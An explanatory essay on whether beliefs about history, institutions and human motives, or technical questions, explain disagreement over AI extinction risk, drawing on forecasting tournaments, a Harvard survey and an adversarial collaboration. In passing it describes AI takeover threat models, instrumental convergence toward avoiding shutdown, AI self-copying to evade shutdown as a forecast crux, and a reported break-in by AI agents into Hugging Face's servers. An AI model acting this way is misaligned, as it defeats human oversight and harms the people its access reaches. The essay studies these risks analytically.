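# Do background beliefs about human nature and history explain disagreement over AI risk?

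## What would it mean for background beliefs to explain the disagreement?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Researchers call either outcome an existential catastrophe and often state its probability as a single percentage, called p(doom). Some fear that people will use very capable AI to make biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, while others mainly fear that humans will lose control of the AI systems. Informed people disagree enormously about how likely any of this is.

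Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance at 99.99% (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gives about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, put the odds of extinction within a decade at over 10% in a post that Axios covered (*AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for work on neural networks, has said 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, told Forlini he is not worried "at all" (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf that "superintelligence",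 meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a term from science fiction (*Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 2026). Expertise in the field evidently does not settle the matter, since Hinton and LeCun won the Turing Award for the same line of work.

### What the numbers measure

Some of the spread comes from people answering different questions. Hubinger's figure is for literal extinction within ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes other than extinction. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of existential catastrophe either. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) surveys several candidates, including a loss of humanity's potential and a loss of expected value.

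*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, uses a stricter definition because forecasters need a question that can be resolved. The definition covers extinction, or a collapse in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or population below one million, for at least a million years. It excludes a future in which AI permanently rules over billions of living people in a working economy. Anyone whose main fear is loss of control should therefore give a lower probability under this definition than under a looser one.

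A single percentage also doesn't show how much its author claims to know. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) gives the example of an observer who has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Based on these, the observer might reasonably give a star a probability of one third, but the die could have anywhere from one to four stars. Lohn proposes splitting an expert's view into three shares that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The probability is the first share divided by the sum of the first two.

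On this scheme, two people can find the case for catastrophe equally strong and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of 250, as the two groups did in a study that Lohn cites. Suppose one person assigns 0.0005 to catastrophe, 0.4995 against it and 0.5 to ignorance, which gives a probability of 0.1%. Another assigns the same 0.0005 to catastrophe but only 0.0015 against it, leaving 0.998 for ignorance, which gives 25%. Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility and suspects that the real groups also differed over the case for catastrophe. The possibility still matters because one person may count a long record of gradual change as evidence against catastrophe, while another dismisses it as uninformative about something new.

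No one can check forecasts of human extinction from AI in the usual way. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting measurable by tying each prediction to an objective outcome and a deadline, then waiting. His research drew attention to superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events within two years. But as Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)*, waiting is little use when the event is the death of everyone. Because no one can score these forecasts, it is more important to ask how people arrive at their numbers.

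### The hypothesis and its technical rival

One hypothesis is that disagreements over AI risk come largely from background beliefs. A background belief is a belief about history, institutions or human motives that a person holds independently of AI and applies to other subjects too. The hypothesis has three parts, and any of them could be right without the others.

Background beliefs about history concern how change happens. Some people think large changes nearly always arrive gradually, while others think history contains real breaks and that AI could be one. Two 2025 publications have come to represent these views. *AI 2027* is a scenario that forecasts a radical transformation of the world by AI within a decade. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology comparable to electricity. In *Common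 Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published by Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring gradual, year-on-year growth, as earlier innovations did.

Beliefs about institutions concern whether governments, companies and courts notice a danger and contain it in time. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy a technology rather than when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene. A reader who thinks governments usually act only after a disaster will find this less reassuring.

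The remaining part is about what drives people. Companies will release systems they do not understand if competition for money and prestige normally overrides caution, but will stop short of that if fear of death, liability and disgrace normally restrains people. Views about motives also affect how someone hears the warnings about AI. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety have an agenda to push, and Harford lists attention and reputation among the reasons people make forecasts.

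The rival explanation is that the camps disagree about technical cruxes, which are questions about AI systems themselves whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. These include how soon AI will far exceed human ability, what goals training will give it, and whether a very capable system would find it hard to kill everyone. Much of the worry about goals rests on instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals would pursue similar means, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Someone who accepts this hypothesis can fear a system that nobody designed to be hostile.

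The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, recalls that in January 2025 his main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. This is a technical point of disagreement, and a person could change sides on it without changing any opinion about history. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written from the *AI 2027* side, also bases its disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor on a claim about AI, namely that within two to ten years it will enter a loop of self-improvement and the resulting models will make earlier estimates of its limits irrelevant.

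Background beliefs and beliefs about AI overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks lie outside the systems and better technical design cannot remove them. This is a claim about AI, but it depends heavily on a view of how organisations and economies work. Beliefs about how fast technology spreads are the hardest to classify. People hold general views about this, based on electricity or the internet, but one can also try to measure how fast AI itself is spreading, and the two sides disagree even about the present. Those who see rapid adoption point to the hundreds of millions of people who can use a new model almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having access to a model does not mean using it, and note that nearly a year after ChatGPT gained its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any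 given day.

One workable way to classify such a belief is by the evidence a person would cite for it. The belief is background if they would cite how long factories took to reorganise around electric motors, and technical if they would cite usage data for chatbots. Many people would cite both, in which case the belief belongs partly to each explanation.

Suppose a sceptic and a concerned person exchanged their views of history, institutions and motives but kept everything they know specifically about AI. If their estimates of the risk then roughly swapped, background beliefs would explain the disagreement. If the estimates hardly changed, the rival technical explanation would be right. In an intermediate case, the exchange would first change their technical expectations, because a person who now thinks that the world changes slowly also comes to expect slow progress in AI. The technical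 disagreement would then be real, but it would result from a background belief. Finding that background beliefs explain the disagreement would not show who is right, since a background belief can be well founded.

### What one piece of evidence does to two priors

Probability theory shows why people who start with different beliefs can still disagree after seeing a great deal of evidence. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before weighing the evidence under discussion. It often comes from a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new event is. Past technologies are one reference class for AI, and none of them has ended humanity. Past arrivals of a more intelligent species are another, and in those cases the less intelligent species have often fared badly. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of new evidence by how much more probable that evidence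 is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Bayes' rule combines the two, and it is simplest in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In a 2023 adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find what divides them, the two camps' median priors for catastrophe were 0.1% and 25%. Two people with those priors have odds of 1 to 999 and 1 to 3, so the second person's odds are 333 times the first's. If both see evidence that they agree is ten times as probable with a coming catastrophe as without one, their odds become 10 to 999 and 10 to 3, or about 1% and 77%. Both have responded correctly and to the same degree, yet the gap between them has grown from 25 percentage points to 76. The ratio of their odds is still 333, because both odds were multiplied by ten.

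| Likelihood ratio | Prior of 0.1% becomes | Prior of 25% becomes | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.01% | 3.2% | 3.2 |
| 1 (no information) | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 76.9% | 75.9 |
| 100 | 9.1% | 97.1% | 88.0 |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 99.7% | 49.7 |
| 10,000 | 90.9% | 99.97% | 9.1 |

Evidence for catastrophe has to be extremely strong before it brings the two people's probabilities close together near 100%. Reassuring evidence shrinks the gap in percentage points much sooner, but only because both probabilities approach zero. At 3.2% and 0.01%, one person still thinks catastrophe is more than 300 times as likely as the other does. Whether the disagreement has narrowed can therefore depend on whether we measure it in percentage points or as a ratio.

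The arithmetic assumes that both people read the evidence in the same way, and often they do not. In July 2026 agents built by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A worried observer might think such an event ten times as likely if catastrophe lies ahead as if it does not, which is a likelihood ratio of ten. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did what people had asked of them and that their enclosures were leaky and badly designed. Someone who takes that view may think such break-ins equally likely either way, which is a likelihood ratio of one. The sceptic then stays at 0.1%, the worried observer goes to 77%, and the ratio of their odds rises from 333 to 3,330.

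Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worldview as a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence and other parts that reinforce one another. If they are right, background beliefs affect both a person's prior and how that person interprets each new event. But Bayesian updating works the same way wherever the prior and likelihood ratios come from, so a firm technical conviction would persist in the same way.

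### Four tests

Nobody can swap two people's views of history, so the evidence has to be indirect. If background beliefs explain most of the disagreement over AI risk, we should be able to observe four things.

**Argument should move few people.** People form background beliefs over decades, on other subjects, so a few weeks of discussion about AI should not change them. If people moved a long way towards the other side after hearing its best case, that would count against the hypothesis, because it would mean they had mostly lacked information. But this test only works if the participants know the arguments. Gowers describes the debate as layers of objection and rejoinder, and says that until recently his own objections came from the bottom layer. A group that never gets past that layer may keep its views simply because it has not yet heard the replies.

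**Near-term facts should close little of the gap.** One way to test this is to look for what Rosenberg and colleagues call a convergent crux, a question whose answer should, in expectation, leave two people disagreeing less than before. If both camps said their estimates would nearly meet once they learned whether AI systems could copy themselves and evade shutdown by 2030, that would strongly support the rival explanation that the disagreement is technical. If they said their estimates would stay far apart, that would support the background-beliefs explanation less than it seems to. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the collaboration, notes that if a single question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the people involved would probably disagree less already. The decisive technical facts may also emerge only later. Irving expects the basic disputes about AI to stay open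 until it is too late to change course, and such disputes could still be entirely technical.

**If background beliefs explain the disagreement, the camps should also differ on subjects other than AI.** A technical conviction about AI should not affect opinions about pandemics, nuclear weapons or economic growth, so if the camps differ only over AI, their difference is not one of background beliefs. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its study applied the same test to trust in long theoretical arguments, which counts as a difference in worldview only if people extend it to most questions and may otherwise be special pleading. Another commenter suggested that this style of reasoning might follow from the position, because anyone who predicts a departure from all precedent has to argue from theory, whatever their habits elsewhere. Comparisons should therefore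 use questions on which precedent favors neither camp.

**If background beliefs explain the disagreement, they should predict views of AI risk even when measured without mentioning AI.** A researcher could ask people how quickly societies change, how far they trust governments or how selfish they think others are, and then ask about AI. If the answers did not predict estimates of the risk, or stopped predicting them once the researcher controlled for technical expectations, the hypothesis would be much less convincing. The second result would be harder to interpret, because background beliefs may affect the estimates by shaping technical expectations. The correlation would also have to be strong, not just in the expected direction. Even a weak correlation can be statistically significant in a large survey, but it cannot account for estimates that differ more than a hundredfold.

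## How far apart are forecasters, and does argument bring them closer?

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants estimated the chances of disaster from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other causes, and spent months trying to change one another's minds. The results bear on two of the four tests because they show how much people changed their forecasts after hearing the other side on AI, and whether those most worried about AI also worried more about other dangers.

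### How the tournament worked

About half the participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change or biological threats. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Those numbers are almost certainly swapped, because 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI.

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, calls its participants a convenience sample in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which of them were experts. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, and some of the most alarmed experts may have preferred to spend the time reducing those risks. The tournament may therefore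 have missed some of the least and most worried people.

In the first stage, each person forecast without seeing anyone else's numbers. In the second, superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts worked with experts from all the fields. The organisers then merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Everyone answered the core questions about catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. Their written reasons came to more than five million words.

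It is hard to pay people for accurate forecasts about 2100 because nobody will wait that long for a bonus. For short-run questions, the organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to earn most by stating the probability they really believe. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts and earned more the closer they came. Karger and colleagues had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public with short-run questions. People asked to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as those paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. To reward persuasion, the organisers gave cash prizes to participants whose comments and explanations their team-mates voted most useful.

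For long-run questions, the organisers mainly report the participants' own estimates, which carried no direct reward. Scott Alexander points out in *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that waiting for the outcome would not have done much to show whose estimates were better either. Forecasters who put the chance of extinction at 0.38% and 3% give survival a 99.62% and 97% chance respectively. If humanity survives, the likelihood ratio between the two views is only about 1.03, which is almost no evidence for either.

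### What the two groups estimated

The organisers defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. If an AI seized permanent control but left most people alive, that would count as neither. The table gives each group's median. The expert figures for AI and nuclear weapons come from specialists in those fields, and the expert totals across all causes come from all the experts.

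| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from natural causes such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 0.9 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
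| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6.0 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the two groups' forecasts differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. But the ratio between their forecasts is nearly as large for extinction from nuclear weapons as for extinction from AI.

The choice of measure also determines whether the gap between the two groups grows or shrinks for later dates. For extinction from AI by 2030, the AI experts' median was 1 in 5,000 and the superforecasters' was 1 in a million, a ratio of 200. The ratio falls to about 37 for 2050 and about 8 for 2100, but the difference grows from 0.02 percentage points for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100.

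The eightfold gap between the two groups' medians understates how much informed people disagree, because opinions varied widely within each group and the gaps between individuals are far larger. Some superforecasters were more worried than the typical expert, and Alexander, who did not take part in the tournament, put extinction from AI at 33%.

The groups agreed more about priorities. Hadshar reports that when the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The organisers also asked how they would divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second. Evidently, a forecaster could think the risk from AI was low and still think it deserved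 more attention than it was getting.

### Did worry about AI go with worry about other dangers?

Superforecasters also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from any cause than the other group did. A disagreement about AI alone would have made these totals differ, because they include AI, which both groups considered the most likely cause of extinction.

The separate figures for nuclear weapons avoid this problem, but they come from different experts, since nuclear specialists gave the 0.55% and AI specialists gave the 3% for AI. Each group was more worried than the superforecasters about its own field. That could mean that experts generally see the world as dangerous, or that people go into a field because its danger worries them.

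Comparing the same person's answers on different subjects is more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' estimates of the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats were highly correlated. The background-beliefs hypothesis predicts this. Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that the participants differed in how fragile or resilient they thought the world was.

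Karger also offered an explanation that involves no general outlook. Someone who expects very capable AI may think it will make biological weapons easier to build and nuclear war more likely, and so raise all three estimates because of a single belief about AI. We can't tell from the correlation alone whether this or a belief in a fragile world is the explanation.

The forecasts for natural extinction help a little, because AI should not affect the number of asteroids. The two groups' medians were almost identical, which counts against the idea that experts are pessimistic about everything or overstate every small probability. It also counts somewhat against the simplest version of the fragility explanation, since a belief that humanity recovers badly from shocks should raise the estimate for asteroids too. However, natural extinction has the best historical record of these risks, and a good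 record can produce agreement between people whose outlooks differ. Alexander observes in Astral Codex Ten that the groups gave similar answers where past data were clear and diverged on things that had never happened, such as global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and dangerous AI.

A forecaster can give a high estimate for AI risk without giving high estimates for every other risk. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives personal estimates for the period to 2120, which Hadshar compares with the superforecasters'. Ord's 10% for AI is about 26 times their estimate, and his 3.3% for engineered pathogens is 330 times theirs, but his 0.1% for nuclear war is only about 1.4 times their 0.074%. Ord counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, not only extinction, which should raise all his figures. Even so, he and the superforecasters differ mainly on the two new technologies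 and nearly agree on nuclear weapons, which people have lived with since 1945.

If a general outlook explains the correlation, it is probably narrower than pessimism. It may be a view about how well humanity copes with dangers it creates, especially new ones whose frequency can't be estimated from the past. That would still be a background belief, because it applies to laboratories and pathogens as well as to AI. But the tournament's only evidence of such a view comes from estimates of catastrophe, and the organisers did not measure opinions about history or institutions separately.

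### Four months of argument

Before any discussion, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had fallen from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

The superforecasters had moved away from the experts, since both medians went down. If each group had been persuading the other, the superforecasters' lower median should have risen. It is more likely that both groups saw something reassuring, or that only the experts found the other side convincing. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that news about AI safety at the time might have contributed, and put little weight on the change. It is statistically significant only if one treats the forecasts as independent, but the participants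 had been talking to each other for months. Part of the change may also reflect who stayed, since a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement put the dropout rates at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

The organisers conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) that neither side materially changed the other's views. They argue that this would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents sifting evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no embarrassing result will correct them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

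The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. The two groups' priors were so far apart that their failure to converge is not, by itself, a sign of bias. And anyone who expects the danger to come from systems much more capable than those of 2024 would make unremarkable forecasts for 2024, however carefully they had reasoned. Karger made a similar point in the interview, noting that an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line near its beginning.

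The overestimates of other people's worry are more informative, because the participants who best predicted what others would say gave much lower estimates of the risk. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of experts on this measure gave a median 0.24% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the top fifth of superforecasters gave 0.088%. But that top fifth included only five experts, and the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. Knowing what one's colleagues think may have little to do with judging AI correctly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that accuracy on the short-run questions favoured neither view of the risk.

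### Had the participants heard the arguments?

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander doubts that the participants understood the arguments they were rejecting. Many of them, possibly including some of the AI experts, had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before. Alexander thinks that even a smart person probably couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

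The account of Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, supports this. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met. The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 of 59 questions and encouraged them to look at more, which left little time for the central disagreements about AI. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was another round of hype, and McCluskey found no way to get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who didn't see how an AI could understand causality. After McCluskey pointed to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that person began to think the problem might be solvable, though McCluskey suspected the person had other underlying doubts.

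This anecdote favours the technical explanation, because a technical answer changed someone's mind on a technical point. But McCluskey also recalls that sceptics cited earlier technologies, such as the internet, which had added less to economic growth than people predicted. They concluded that those who forecast the biggest effects from a new technology tend to be wrong. Pearl's work has no bearing on that belief, and only an argument about history, or about why AI differs from the internet, could change it.

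Other participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, by which time the details had faded from memory. Karger read the discussions as they happened and told Rodriguez and Harris that some were excellent, while others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something they did not understand. One kind of exchange was about whom to trust rather than about AI. An expert would cite Ord's estimates, and a superforecaster would reply that these were one philosopher's opinion and not evidence.

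The Forecasting Research Institute found that few minds changed even among the most active participants, which counts against Alexander's objection. Low effort therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although active participants may still have spent little time on AI. The Institute's next study, the 2023 adversarial collaboration, tested the objection by having the two camps focus only on AI.

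Alexander moved from 33% to between 20% and 25% after reading the results, out of respect for the forecasters' track records. But hearing McCluskey's account of what the superforecasters had argued made Alexander less willing to defer to them.

### One hour at Harvard

People new to the subject can change their views quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, taken immediately before and after an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked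 questions for another 13.

Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Most gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The change depended strongly on how much respondents had already heard or read about the arguments.

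| Previous familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Same | Lowered estimate | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern fits Alexander's suspicion that an argument persuades people mostly when they first hear it. It also suggests a limit to persuasion, because people who already knew the arguments well hardly changed their views. The fall among the experts comes from two people out of ten and could easily be chance.

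We can learn little from the survey about why sceptics remain sceptical. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of them put the risk at 40% or more before it began. Soares gave the talk, advocated the view under discussion and co-wrote the study. The study had no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted beyond the evening. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard the talk may have felt pressure to give higher figures, even anonymously.

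Before the event, people who knew little about the arguments gave estimates similar to those of people who knew them well, so unfamiliarity had not made people in this audience sceptical. The event raised the newcomers' estimates by an average of 12 points in an hour, whereas the superforecasters' estimates fell slightly over months of discussion. Either the tournament conveyed the arguments much worse than Soares did, or the two audiences started with different beliefs.

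### How the question changes the answer

All these numbers depend on how researchers ask for them. Karger's team also surveyed several hundred members of the public. Their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between those of the superforecasters and the AI experts. The team then showed the same people eight or ten unlikely events with their known probabilities, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

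Nobody had given these people a new argument about AI. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most people have little sense of the difference between 2% and one in 300,000, because they seldom deal with events that rare. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once took an optimistic position on the chance of extinction from AI and put it at about 15%. Many people may want to say "possible but very unlikely" and pick whatever number seems to fit the scale in front of them.

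It is unclear whether the second set of answers was better. When the team removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability still on it. They may have meant that the risk was as small as the form allowed. The second version also used odds instead of percentages, and readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about which change mattered more.

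Reference points can also raise an estimate and make it more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that someone in the United States dies of a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below one in a million. After hearing that the chance of dying from lightning was about one in 300,000, she raised her guess to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of roughly one in 50,000. But a revised guess about extinction from AI can't be checked this way, because there is no known frequency to compare it with.

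Fixed answer bands can also hide disagreement. The lowest band in the survey by Kestin and Soares was "under 5%". The tournament's superforecasters, at 0.38%, and its AI experts, at 3%, would both have chosen it, and the data would have shown no difference between them.

Both groups in the tournament answered the same questions, so format could explain the gap between them only if one group was more sensitive to the wording. A member of the Institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, expected both groups to be less sensitive than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. As of the 2024 interview, Karger's team had not yet tried the experiment on either group.

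Differences in how people express small probabilities could, however, produce some of the correlation between worries about different risks. Suppose one participant writes 1% for anything very unlikely and another writes 0.01%. The first will look more worried about AI, nuclear war and pandemics, even if the two hold the same view of the world. For asteroids, both can look up a frequency, so they will agree. The tournament's results show this pattern, but a difference in outlook would also produce it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking participants to rank the risks, or by asking about human institutions in questions that don't require small probabilities.

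## Do the two sides expect different things from the technology?

In April and May 2023, the eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration spent eight weeks looking for the facts that divided them, preferably ones that anyone could check by 2030. If the disagreement is technical, such a search should find the technical questions behind it.

### Who took part, and how far they moved

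Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants for their opposing views on AI risk. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had argued well for that estimate. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected each of them to give a probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended some of the concerned group. Nobody came from the middle ground, so the gap between the camps partly reflects how the organisers chose them and doesn't show how far informed people disagree in general.

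The sceptics prepared by reading *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and other material on AI risk. They could also question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which each had to summarise the other's view and then suggest possible cruxes. Participants argued mostly in writing, on a forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

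Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, strictly defined as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years.

| Camp | Median at the start | Range at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 4% to 65% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two medians fell from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, and the concerned median went from 250 times the sceptics' to 167 times. Six of the concerned lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments explain little of this. Three of the six cited the attention AI had begun to get from governments and the public that spring, after the release of GPT-4. One had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another had moved some probability from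 catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues have since published the work in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (2025). Small changes of mind are common in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in other adversarial collaborations. Asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars usually had new experimental results to consider, whereas the participants in the AI study had mostly each other's opinions.

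The strict definition of existential catastrophe explains some of the gap, but not most of it. The organisers also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, which could leave billions alive. The median sceptic put the probability at 1%, ten times the figure for existential catastrophe, while the median concerned participant put it at 32%.

### Could each side state the other's case?

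Alexander suspected that forecasters were rejecting arguments they had never absorbed. To test this, the organisers finished with a survey that asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side.

When the concerned spoke for the sceptics, they said that extinction would require many unprecedented things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, that the case for danger is mostly theory, and that people would have time to bring a dangerous system under control. The sceptics had made all of these points themselves. Speaking for the concerned, the sceptics mentioned rapid progress, instrumental convergence, commercial pressure to cut corners and the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend). They also recognised that past frequencies are a poor guide to something unprecedented. The concerned made all of these points too.

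Each summary left something out. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the sceptics had omitted the first item on the concerned list, that survival also requires many things to go right. The concerned mostly left out the sceptics' claim that 2100 is too early for AI to be that dangerous, though one of them, under the alias Quentin, called the delay in working AI into the economy the sceptics' most interesting point. The forecasts below show that timing was one of the largest differences between the camps.

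Rosenberg and colleagues call this evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because the organisers themselves judged how well the summaries matched and did not ask participants whether the other side had understood them. Seven sceptics and six concerned participants were satisfied with the opposing group, but some people on both sides complained of being misunderstood. Still, ignorance of the basic case cannot explain why the sceptics' median estimate moved by only 0.02 percentage points, since they had done the reading and could repeat the argument.

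### How to measure a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each and four that they worked on for about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely an event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated each participant's probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen. They could do this because the probabilities for the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is, must average to the participant's overall estimate.

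To compare the questions, they used two measures. *Value of information* is how much one person expects to learn about the final outcome from the answer to a crux. It builds on the logarithmic score, which grades a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If an answer moves someone's probability of catastrophe from p to q, the expected improvement in their score is

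D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average of this over the two possible answers:

value of information = P(yes) × D(q if yes, p) + P(no) × D(q if no, p)

In an example from the report, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Measured with base-10 logarithms, the answer to this question is worth 0.0045 to her. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217, so the question gives her about 2% of the maximum. That would have made it one of the better questions for the concerned camp. For each person's single most informative question, Rosenberg and colleagues found a median of 5.3% of the maximum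 among the concerned and 9.5% among the sceptics.

Some much-discussed questions had no informational value for the median person in either camp, including whether US economic growth would average 4% or more until 2030 and whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before deploying them. Among questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each camp was whether people it already trusted would change their minds.

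*Value of discrimination* applies to two people and measures how much closer the answer to a crux should bring them. The distance between their estimates depends on what each would gain, in logarithmic score, by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right. Adding the two gains together gives, for estimates a and b,

distance = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

The two people may also disagree about how likely the event is, so the calculation uses a compromise, the geometric mean of their odds.

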